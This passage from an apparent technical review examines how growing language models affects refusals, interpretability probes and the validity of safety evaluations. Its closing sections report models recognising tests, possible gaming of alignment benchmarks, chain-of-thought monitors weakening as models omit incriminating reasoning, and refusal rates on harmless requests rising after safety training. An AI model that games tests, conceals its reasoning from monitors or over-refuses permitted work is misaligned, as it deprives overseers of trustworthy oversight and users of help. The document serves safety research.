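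Two other methods transfer refusals more directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing only the direction associated with refusal into a fine-tuned model's weights. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and uses the next-token scores of a separate, safety-trained model while the main model writes its answer. A grown model could use the chat version of its source model this way, even if the two models have different shapes. ALIGNBEAM reached refusal rates of 78% to 94% on adversarial requests, but it made Llama-3.1-8B much too cautious. Refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 5.6% to 40.0%.

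### Safety experts in selected layers

Developers can also add parameters to make a model safer. In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) upcycled three layers of a chat model and trained the added experts to handle harmful requests.

They chose the layers by training a linear probe on each one to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe's input is the layer's vector for the request's last token. A layer's score is the probe's prediction error on examples held out from its training, so a low score means the layer separates the two kinds of request well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layers were 13, 17 and 18.

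In each chosen layer, the original feed-forward layer became the general expert, and three copies of it became safety experts. The router picks two experts per token and rescales their gates to add up to 1, so the model's output is unchanged at first. Training then had two stages:

- **Training the safety experts.** The router could not select the general expert, which stayed frozen. The safety experts and routers trained on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. In the Llama model, this stage trained 1.59 billion parameters.
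- **Training the routers.** All the experts stayed frozen, and only the routers' 49,000 parameters trained, on the same harmful requests plus 915 harmless ones. An additional loss rewarded the routers for sending harmful requests to the safety experts and harmless ones to the general expert.

The Llama model grew from 8.03 billion parameters to 9.62 billion, and the computation it needed rose by 7.3%. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, its share of safe answers rose from 65.2% to 90.8%, compared with 77.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The definition of a safe answer was generous, however, because another language model rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counted as unsafe.

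The WildJailbreak score depended on which layers held the safety experts, and it was 76.0% when they were in layers 8, 9 and 10. These layers overlap with the region that Zong and colleagues found most important for transferring refusals, so the best place to add safety training may differ from the place where existing refusals are strongest. A developer who deepens a model would have to search for the best layers again, because the layers have moved.

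Some of the added safety came from caution, as the upcycled and fine-tuned models also refused more harmless requests. On a difficult set of such requests, the original Llama model fully or partly refused 28.4%, the upcycled model 39.8% and the fine-tuned model 40.9%. The upcycled model gave more partial refusals, which may still contain a useful answer.

The operator can adjust the balance with a setting called the safety temperature, which runs from 0 to 1. Higher values raise the safety experts' router scores and lower the general expert's. At 0, the model behaves like the original. A safety result for such a model therefore applies only to the setting used in the test.

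### A new layer with adjustable strength

In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) added a whole layer instead. They copied the model's first layer, set the copy's output matrices to zero as in *LLAMA PRO*, and placed it before the original. Then they trained only the new layer, using pairs of answers in which people or an automated judge had preferred one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the new layer made up about 2% of the parameters.

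When the model runs, each token takes two paths, one through the new layer and one around it. The model combines the resulting next-token scores as

$$\lambda\,h_{\text{with}} + (1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{without}}.$$

If a token scores 3 with the layer and 1 without it, the combined score is 2 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 5 at $\lambda = 2$. Values of $\lambda$ above 1 exaggerate what the layer learned. The two paths share the same stored weights, but running both takes more computation and memory than running one.

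On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the Llama model won 3.6% of comparisons without the layer, 24.4% at $\lambda = 1$ and 34.3% at $\lambda = 2$. Training all the weights on the same preferences gave a win rate of 26.2%. The side effects were larger in Qwen2.5-7B, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.2% without the layer to 72.7% at $\lambda = 1$ and 65.5% at $\lambda = 2$. Its answers to follow-up questions also got worse.

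Zhu and colleagues showed that a new layer can learn much of what preference training teaches while the original weights stay unchanged. They measured helpfulness and truthfulness but not refusals, so whether the layer can learn refusals equally well is untested.

### When a few experts do most of the refusing

Mixtures of experts pose a problem for any kind of safety training. If refusals depend mainly on a few experts, the model is safe only as long as its routers send harmful requests to those experts. The routers may send an unusual harmful request to experts that never learned to refuse.

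In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that harmful requests used a much narrower set of experts than general requests did. In most of their tests, losing the experts most active on harmful requests reduced safety more than losing the same number at random.

Ordinary safety training can hide this weakness. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a small model, OLMoE, until it answered 99% to 100% of disguised harmful requests safely. When they made the fine-tuned model send the same requests to the experts the original model had used, the share answered safely fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the apparent improvement had come from sending requests to different experts, and the experts that had given harmful answers were only partly repaired.

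Their method, RASA, repairs those experts directly. It compares plain harmful requests that the model refuses with disguised versions that it answers. For each expert, it calculates

$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{disguised}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain}).$$

An expert that is active on 30% of the disguised requests and 10% of the plain ones gets a value of 0.2. RASA trains the experts with the highest values to refuse while the routers stay frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the routers to treat a disguised request more like its plain version, and alternates between these two steps.

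Training on three kinds of disguise raised the share of disguised requests that OLMoE answered safely from between 10% and 47% to between 98% and 100%. Models trained on a single kind of disguise still answered 94% to 96% safely when their original routes were restored. Undoing the changes to the repaired experts lowered the share of safe answers from 100% to 31%, while undoing changes to the same number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. This is good evidence that the method had found experts that mattered for safety.

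RASA usually left Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, vulnerable to kinds of disguise that were missing from its training. After training on all three kinds, the model refused 24% of harmless requests, up from 5%. When an automated attacker adapted over several turns, about half of its attempts still succeeded, even with a version of RASA made for conversations.

MESA spreads refusals across more experts and chooses them differently. It ranks experts by how often a mixture of safety and general text activates them, and gives each a training cost of

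$$C(f) = \frac{1}{(f+a)(100-f)^2},$$

where $f$ runs from 0 for the most used expert to 100 for the least used, and $a$ is a constant. With $a = 20$, the cost is 1/200,000 at the top of the ranking, 1/256,000 at $f = 20$ and 1/11,000 at $f = 90$. The cheapest experts are therefore well used, but not the most used. Sun, Huang and colleagues chose this shape because the busiest safety experts had little left to gain, while training rarely used experts damaged general abilities. MESA trains the chosen experts on safety data and adjusts the routers to use them for harmful requests, while keeping the routes of ordinary requests close to the old ones.

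| Model and training | Safe answers on WildJailbreak | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, original | 43.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MESA | 90.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 75.3% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MESA | 97.7% | 96.4% |

MESA's biggest advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was in preserving mathematical ability, although the Qwen model lost about five to six points on tests of programming and advanced science. The evidence that spreading refusals makes them harder to bypass is more mixed. An attack aimed at routing never succeeded against either the MESA or the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

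Neither group examined how growth affects the distribution of refusals across experts, so this evidence applies only indirectly to upcycled models. A chat model upcycled with exact copies would start with refusals spread even more widely than MESA aims for, though they could become concentrated as the experts specialise.

### Whether growth itself makes a model safer

Sun, Yu and colleagues included a comparison that helps test whether adding parameters improves safety, as UpSafe might suggest. They trained the same added experts in a single stage, with the same examples and number of passes as the ordinary fine-tuning. The table averages their results over six models.

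| Version | Safe answers | XSTest requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.4% | 93.2% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no growth | 87.1% | 82.6% | 65.9% |
| Added experts, one training stage | 86.8% | 84.1% | 70.0% |
| Added experts, two training stages | 91.0% | 85.1% | 70.4% |

The LoRA fine-tuning trained 20 to 34 million parameters and the single-stage version trained 1.6 to 1.9 billion, but the two were about equally safe. The added experts helped preserve general ability, but safety improved further only with the two-stage training. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that adding three layers instead of one slightly lowered the Llama model's Arena-Hard score. Extra capacity seems useful mainly because it gives developers a separate place to put safety training.

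Growing a model for capability creates no such separation by default. The new parameters learn from ordinary text, the old ones usually train too, and nothing in the training objective protects refusals. Even a protected model can lose some of its safety. When Sun, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their upcycled Llama model on mathematics data in which one example in ten was harmful, its WildJailbreak score fell from 90.8% to 76.8%, although they had frozen the safety experts and routers. The model fine-tuned in the ordinary way fell from 77.6% to 33.6%. The researchers did not test training the safety experts and routers as well, which most continued pretraining would do.

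## Whether interpretability findings still apply

Interpretability tools such as probes and steering vectors may no longer fit a model after it has grown. If the growth operator is function-preserving, a developer can work out how to adjust the tools without running experiments. Once training resumes, the developer can only find out whether the tools still work by testing them on the grown model.

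### How researchers make the tools

A linear probe has one weight for each entry of the activation vector $h$. It computes $w \cdot h + b$, and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples so that, for instance, a positive result means the request is harmful.

A steering vector is often the difference between two averages. In *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues ran chat models on 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. If the harmful average were (4, 1) and the harmless average were (1, 1), the safety direction would be (3, 0). Pushing activations along this direction makes the model refuse more often.

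A sparse autoencoder computes a strength $f_i(h)$ for each of its features and rebuilds the activation vector from the features' directions $d_i$:

$$\hat h = \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i + b.$$

Training rewards an accurate $\hat h$ built from few active features. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature to work out what it represents.

*SafeEvo* finds refusal circuits by training an on/off switch for every neuron in the feed-forward layers. The search favours a small set of neurons that produces refusals by itself and whose removal makes the model comply. In three base models, the circuits contained less than 1% of the feed-forward neurons.

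### Adjusting the tools right after growth

HyperCloning, which doubles a model's width, turns every activation vector $h$ into two stacked copies, $[h; h]$. A probe then needs half its old weight on each copy:

$$\begin{bmatrix} w/2 \\ w/2 \end{bmatrix} \cdot \begin{bmatrix} h \\ h \end{bmatrix} = \tfrac12\, w \cdot h + \tfrac12\, w \cdot h = w \cdot h.$$

For example, a probe with weights (1, −2) outputs 1 on the activations (3, 1). After doubling, a probe with weights (0.5, −1, 0.5, −1) also outputs 1 on the activations (3, 1, 3, 1).

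A steering vector $v$ becomes $[v; v]$ without halving, because each copy of the activations has to move as far as the original did. For a sparse autoencoder, the developer duplicates both the encoder weights that read the activations and the decoder directions that rebuild them, but halves only the encoder weights.

| Growth operator | Probe | Steering vector | Where to apply them |
|---|---|---|---|
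| Doubling the width | $[w/2; w/2]$ | $[v; v]$ | same layer |
| Widening with new entries set to zero | $[w; 0]$ | $[v; 0]$ | same layer |
| Adding layers that contribute nothing | $w$ | $v$ | same original layer, under its new number |
| Upcycling with exact copies and gates that add up to 1 | $w$ | $v$ | same layer |

Adding layers that do nothing changes only the layer numbers. *LLAMA PRO* added a new layer after every four, so layer 20 of the source model became layer 24 of the grown one. A probe made for the output of layer 20 works on the output of layer 24. At first it works equally well on the output of layer 25, which is new, but training makes the two outputs differ.

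Depth up-scaling does not preserve the model's function, but some probes still give exactly the same readings. In SOLAR, each token first passes through the source model's layers 1 to 24 in their original order, so the activations there are unchanged and a probe from layer 12 is unaffected. A probe from layer 28 has to move to layer 44, where the activations have passed through 16 extra layers. A steering vector at layer 12 may still have a different effect, because the model processes the result differently after layer 24.

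Upcycling with exact copies leaves the residual stream unchanged, but it copies each feed-forward neuron into every expert. Researchers studying a circuit in those layers therefore have to switch off all the copies of a neuron to remove it. Widening causes a similar problem, since switching off one copy of a split neuron removes only half of its contribution.

### Information the old probe cannot detect

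Training can make the two halves of a doubled activation vector different. Any such vector $[a; b]$ is the sum of a shared part and an opposing part:

$$\begin{bmatrix} a \\ b \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} m \\ m \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} d \\ -d \end{bmatrix}, \qquad m = \frac{a+b}{2}, \quad d = \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

The adjusted probe reads $w \cdot m$ from the shared part and $\tfrac12 w \cdot d - \tfrac12 w \cdot d = 0$ from the opposing part. Nothing is lost right after growth, when $d$ is zero, but later training can store new information in $d$, where the probe cannot detect it. If the halves become (5, 1) and (1, 1), their average is still (3, 1), so the probe in the example still reads 1, even though both halves affect later layers.

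Every linear probe is insensitive to most directions, even in the source model. After widening, though, all the tools adjusted by the doubling rule are insensitive to the same half of the new space. A developer could run a hundred old probes and an old sparse autoencoder, and none would detect a change in $d$.

Putting all the probe's weight on the first copy, $[w; 0]$, also gives the right reading at the start, but with the halves (5, 1) and (1, 1) it reads 3 instead of 1. Data from the source model cannot show which reading is better, because that model has only one copy of each entry. Finding out requires collecting activations from the grown model and checking the probe's readings against labels.

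How much information ends up in $d$ is unknown. But HyperCloning's duplicated weights became less alike in most layers during training, so the two halves probably diverge.

### How depth-grown models use their layers

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) is the main direct study of how growth affects a model's internals. The researchers trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, repeatedly copying four trained layers and inserting the copies in the middle of the stack. The larger model ended up with 24 layers. They tried two versions of the method, which sometimes copied slightly different layers, and trained ordinary models of the same sizes on the same data for comparison.

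At 1.7 billion parameters, the grown and ordinary models predicted held-out text about equally well, with losses of 1.96 to 1.97, but their layers worked differently. The grown models answered 16.1% and 18.6% of mathematical word problems correctly, compared with 13.8% for the ordinary model.

Kapl and colleagues trained a small adapter for each layer that turned its activations into a next-token prediction. On a task that required tracking variables, predictions from layer 18 of the ordinary model were about as accurate as its final output. In the grown models, accuracy kept rising until the last layer. A probe meant to anticipate a model's answer might therefore work at layer 18 of an ordinary model but be less accurate at the same layer of a grown one.

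They also swapped groups of layers. Swapping single layers did little damage to any of the models, except near the input. With larger groups, the ordinary model's accuracy fell quickly, while the grown models tolerated swaps of up to four layers fairly well. With groups of eight layers, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped to chance, while the grown models stayed above it.

The order of layers within a block still mattered. Reversing four consecutive layers hurt the grown models much more than swapping whole groups, especially when the four layers spanned two neighbouring blocks. Layers in the same position in each middle block also played similar roles. Attention contributed least in a block's first layer and most in its last, and the third layer drew directly on the output of almost all earlier layers.

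These results suggest that a function found in one layer of a source model may appear in several blocks after growth. Researchers who switch off one component might then see little effect because a similar component in another block performs the same function. They could easily conclude, wrongly, that the component had nothing to do with the behaviour.

Kapl and colleagues did not test whether probes or dictionaries trained on a small model still work after it is grown. They compared grown models with ordinary ones of the same size, not with the smaller models from which they were grown. Their models also grew many times during pretraining, so a finished model that a developer deepens only once may not develop such a regular pattern.

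### Old dictionaries on pruned models

Evidence on reusing existing interpretability tools comes mostly from models that were changed in ways other than growth. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) set between 20% and 60% of the weights in small language models to zero, without retraining the models. They then applied published sparse autoencoders made for the original models. The table shows the share of the variation in activations that these autoencoders failed to reproduce, where 0 is a perfect score.

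| Model | Unpruned | 30% of weights removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, careful pruning | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Gemma 2 2B, careful pruning | 0.267 | 0.283 | 0.373 |
| Gemma 2 2B, smallest weights removed | 0.267 | 0.369 | 0.533 |

The careful method, called Wanda, also uses the typical strength of each weight's input. Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing dictionaries remain usable after moderate pruning with Wanda.

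The result for Gemma 3 is a reason to doubt that conclusion. At 50% pruning, the dictionary still reproduced almost all the variation in the activations, but the model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, which means it could barely predict text. Low reconstruction error therefore cannot show that a model still uses its features in the same way.

If a researcher trains a new dictionary on a grown model and finds few of the old features, growth did not necessarily destroy them. When Borobia and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the *same* model with different random seeds, only 1% to 4% of the features matched closely.

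Switching off a feature that matched well before and after pruning changed the model's predictions about as much as switching off one that matched poorly, with a difference of at most 1.2%. Similarly, a refusal feature that looks the same after growth might have more or less influence on the model's answer than it did before.

### Steering vectors across stages of training

Post-training changes a model's weights but not the network's shape, so researchers can move a steering vector from one version of the model to the other without adjusting it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, then swapped them between related models. The table shows the improvement after each swap as a percentage of what the receiving model gains from its own vectors.

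| Model family | Base to instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned to base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 28% |

Vectors transferred much better forward, from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. This is encouraging for a developer who studies a base model and then post-trains it, although the experiment covered only mathematics and none of the models were grown. However, vectors from a mathematics-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B lowered the instruction-tuned version's performance by about a third as much as its own vectors would have raised it.

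It also matters which layer a vector is applied to. Sinii and colleagues traced a vector's effect through the network and found that the effect soon pointed in a very different direction from the vectors trained for later layers. After a developer adds layers, applying a vector at its old layer number could therefore have a different effect.

A steering vector can also work for a simpler reason than researchers assume. The vector trained for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. Similarly, a refusal vector could look successful if it merely made the model start with an apology.

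### Mapping tools to a larger model

When two models have activation vectors of different lengths, researchers can learn a translation between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a pair of maps,

$$h_B \approx h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad h_A \approx h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow,$$

on activations that a small model A and a larger model B produced from the same text. They also trained the two maps to undo each other. Doubling a model's width is a special case in which the upward map copies the vector and the downward map averages the two halves.

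Chen, Merullo and colleagues applied the small model's sparse autoencoder to the large model by mapping the large model's activations into the small model's space, running the autoencoder and mapping the result back. This worked less well than an autoencoder trained on the large model, partly because the first mapping discards everything that does not fit into the smaller space, just as the adjusted probe discards $d$.

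For two small Pythia models, training a new dictionary from the mapped old one still took 30% to 50% less compute than training from scratch. Probes transferred better than whole dictionaries. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe from the smaller model, used without retraining, was about as accurate on the larger model as a probe trained there.

The researchers took steering vectors that change the language of an answer and moved them between Gemma 2 models with two billion and nine billion parameters. For some languages the moved vector worked as well as the receiving model's own, for others it hardly worked at all, and few fell in between. Vectors for common languages tended to work better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

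Features in another pair of models showed a similar split. Features for sentence structure, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, usually transferred. Features for meaning, such as those for food or animals, tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Features for harmful requests concern meaning, so their transfer may be especially hard to predict. Features that transferred successfully could also have side effects. For example, one feature reduced the activity of an attention head in both models, but also activated another head in the larger one.

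The models in each of these pairs were trained separately. A grown model starts with its source's weights, so mapping activations between the two should be easier, at least early in training. The maps were fitted on ordinary web text, so a developer who wants to monitor a chat model would need to test them on conversations.

Abu Shairah and colleagues moved a safety direction between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 without learning a map, because the two models' activation vectors have the same length. They wrote the direction permanently into the receiving model's weights. The table gives attack success rates on disguised requests from WildJailbreak.

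| Receiving model | Unchanged | With its own direction | With the other model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 81.2% | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 83.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |

The larger model's direction worked better on the smaller model than the smaller model's own direction did. This is surprising because two models can use vectors of the same length but store different information in the same entries. The cross-model test did not include a random direction for comparison, but other results suggest that an arbitrary direction would not have worked. Three out of four directions taken from models trained to ignore safety reduced refusals.

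For a grown model, finding a new direction may be easier than transferring the old one. In one test, a direction found from a single pair of requests raised a model's refusal rate from 89.8% to 99.1%. But adding a direction cannot always make up for lost safety training. Fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 on ordinary instructions lowered its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%, and adding a safety direction afterwards raised it only to 85.5%. Adding the direction before fine-tuning kept the rate at 98.6%. A developer could try the same before growing a model, though nobody has shown that the protection would last through a much longer training run.

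### Refusal circuits that drift

Circuits are harder to carry over than directions because they are more detailed. *SafeEvo* tracked how Llama-3-8B's refusal circuit drifted during safety training, starting the search at each checkpoint from the circuit found at the previous one. The overlap between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one) fell from 98% at the start to 78% after 20 checkpoints.

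Repeated searches of a single checkpoint without this head start produced circuits that overlapped by only 26%. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 41 of every 100 neurons in each. A model therefore has many possible refusal circuits, and a search finds one of them. If a circuit from a source model and one from the grown model overlapped by 26%, the difference could come entirely from the search.

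A circuit's effect on behaviour is better evidence than which neurons it contains. In base Llama-3-8B, switching off the refusal circuit raised the attack success rate from 48.4% to 91.2%, while switching off an equal share of random neurons raised it much less. The isolated circuit also refused every harmful request, but this is less informative because the search did not include harmless requests, which the circuit might have refused as well.

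A circuit may help with later training even if it drifts. *SafeEvo* used the circuit from each base model to decide which weights safety training could change. After supervised safety training restricted in this way, Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 5.7% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 17.0% when training could change all the weights. It also refused only 1.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 18.8%. However, it complied with 62.0% of the harmful requests in XSTest, compared with 50.5% after unrestricted training.

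After function-preserving growth, a developer could work out where the circuit's neurons went and restrict the new safety training to them. No one has tested whether this would still help after long continued pretraining.

### Comparing source and grown model with crosscoders

Instead of moving an old tool, researchers can train one dictionary on two models at once. This tool, a *crosscoder*, uses a single strength $f_j$ for each feature but gives the feature a separate direction in each model:

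$$\hat h^{\text{source}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{source}} + b^{\text{source}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{grown}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{grown}} + b^{\text{grown}}.$$

If a feature's direction has a length near zero in the source model but not in the grown one, it appears to be new. The usual score is

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{grown}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{source}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{grown}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{source}}\rVert)}\right),$$

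which is 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 for a feature found only in the grown model.

So far, researchers have mainly used crosscoders to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features that a standard crosscoder had marked as new in the chat model also existed in the base model.

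The cause was the training penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its two directions. If a concept is present but weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero. A shared concept can also end up split into an "old" feature and a "new" one, because splitting does not increase the penalty. One shared feature with strength $f$ and a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of $f \times (1 + 1) = 2f$. Two separate features with strength $f$, each with a length of 1 in only one model, have a total penalty of $f + f = 2f$.

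To test whether a feature is new to the chat model, Minder and colleagues find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations and divide that by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Minder and colleagues also offer a better training method, BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty on length with a fixed limit on active features per batch, so splitting a concept uses up two places instead of one. Most of the features it marked as new passed the test, including several for different kinds of refusal.

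To check whether the features also affected behaviour, they added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far its predictions were from normal. For the opening words of an answer, the higher-scoring half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap between base and chat activations, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's features together closed 78% for the opening words but only 59% over full answers, so a crosscoder can miss important differences.

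Applying this to a grown model takes some adjustment. After doubling, every feature's direction is $\sqrt2$ times as long in the grown model, because it consists of two copies. The score for a perfectly preserved feature becomes

$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt2 - 1}{\sqrt2}\right) \approx 0.65,$$

which lies outside the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that Minder and colleagues count as shared. Researchers would have to rescale the activations first. Function-preserving growth also offers a useful check that fine-tuning does not. Right after growth, the two models compute the same thing, so any feature that the crosscoder marks as new at corresponding layers must be an error. Training a crosscoder at that point would show how many false findings to expect later.

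Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They reserved some features for each model in advance and let the two share the rest. They found a Qwen feature that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for claims of American superiority. Changing the strength of these features shifted the models' answers as expected.

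In tests on artificial data, where the correct answer was known, this version found more of the features that only one model has than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety work, since overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. But the places reserved for exclusive features fill up whether or not the models differ. To check whether a feature was exclusive, they used a separately trained map to carry it to the other model and compared how steering with it changed each model's answers. If the effects were similar, the feature was probably not exclusive.

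Neither kind of crosscoder can fully explain what growth has changed. Minder and colleagues note that a feature may look new either because training created it or because an existing feature now responds to different inputs, and their method cannot distinguish the two cases. The difference matters for a monitor because an old probe might still work in the second case if someone corrected its threshold.

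### Testing a transferred tool

A developer who wants to keep using an old sparse autoencoder can start by measuring its reconstruction error on the grown model. The test text should include harmful requests and whole conversations, because an autoencoder may do well on ordinary documents and badly on the cases it is needed for. Right after function-preserving growth, the error should match the source model's almost exactly. A large difference means someone adjusted the autoencoder incorrectly. After further training, a higher error shows that the autoencoder is missing something, but the Gemma 3 result suggests that a low error is not strong evidence that it still works.

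If a probe predicts whether the model will refuse, labels from the source model may be wrong for the grown model, because training can change which requests the model refuses. Researchers have to run the grown model and record which requests it refuses. They should also train a new probe on its activations. If the new probe is clearly more accurate than the old one on examples that neither was trained on, the grown model's activations contain relevant information that the old probe misses, perhaps in the differences between duplicated entries in those activations.

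A probe's accuracy can show that information is present even if the model doesn't use it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the answers change. Adding a refusal vector should increase refusals of harmful requests more than adding a random vector of the same length, and it should leave most harmless requests unaffected. Switching off a refusal circuit should impair refusal more than switching off the same number of random neurons. If the effect is weak, researchers should repeat the test on several layers at once, because a depth-grown model may do similar work in more than one block.

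## Whether old evaluation results still count

An evaluation result describes one set of weights, tested in one way. Developers use these results to support three claims about a model: that it cannot do something dangerous, that it does not tend to do it, and that safeguards would catch it if it tried. As the model grows, the old results stop supporting these claims at different times.

| Claim | Right after function-preserving growth | After further training | After new post-training |
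|---|---|---|---|
| "It cannot do this" | holds, unless the test involved fine-tuning | expired | expired |
| "It does not tend to do this" | holds | in doubt from the first steps | needs a new test |
| "Our safeguards catch it" | holds for safeguards that read text | in doubt, more so as ability rises | needs a new test |

With an operator that changes the output, such as stacking, all three claims are in doubt from the start.

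Unfavorable safety results from the source model are more likely to still apply to the grown model than favorable ones. If the source model could explain how to make a dangerous substance, the developer should assume that the grown model still can, even if it now refuses.

### Claims that the model cannot do something

KT's deepened model more than tripled its score on school mathematics during the training after growth, which is direct evidence that an inability can disappear quickly.

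Evaluators sometimes fine-tune a model on a dangerous task before they test it, to see what a determined user could get out of it. If the model still fails, that result applies only to the model they tested. A larger model grown from it can respond differently to the same fine-tuning, even if the two models gave identical outputs before fine-tuning.

Safety assessments of the most advanced models depend a good deal on what those models cannot do. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. The evaluation group METR reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the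 models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Still, it shows that a developer who grew a model with this kind of safety assessment would lose the main reason for thinking the model safe. That reason is the model's limited ability, which growth is supposed to increase.

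A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data and covered the risk that AI might speed up AI research. The reviewers agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests in this area had saturated. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show what the model is unable to do. If growth brings a model to that point, the developer needs harder tasks, and has to run the source model on them too to compare the two.

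### Claims that the model does not tend to do something

A model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same. Zheng and colleagues removed a chat model's refusals with ten training examples. A grown model gets far more training than that, so a refusal rate measured before growth is little more than a baseline.

An unchanged score can mislead as well, because models increasingly recognise tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a source model rarely notices that it is being tested and its grown version usually does, the two could get the same score even if the grown model behaves worse in ordinary use.

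Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the related problem that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. A developer that grows a model could easily cause this by using the old test prompts in the new post-training, since they are already available and cover exactly the behaviour the developer wants to restore. This would raise the score without showing that the model behaves better on anything else.

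### Claims that safeguards catch it

Safeguards depend on the model to different degrees. A filter that reads only the user's request works as well after growth as before, at least on the same requests. If it misses a harmful request, though, a more capable model may give a more useful answer. A filter that reads the model's answers may do worse if further training changes how the model writes.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model most. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second language model can read this text and a log of the first model's actions, and flag signs of misbehaviour. This works well only if the first model needs to write down its reasoning and does not leave out the incriminating parts.

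AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that both conditions are weakening, based on the institute's tests of models before release. In the accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

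Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Anyone who built a safeguard on that finding had reason to test it again within the year.

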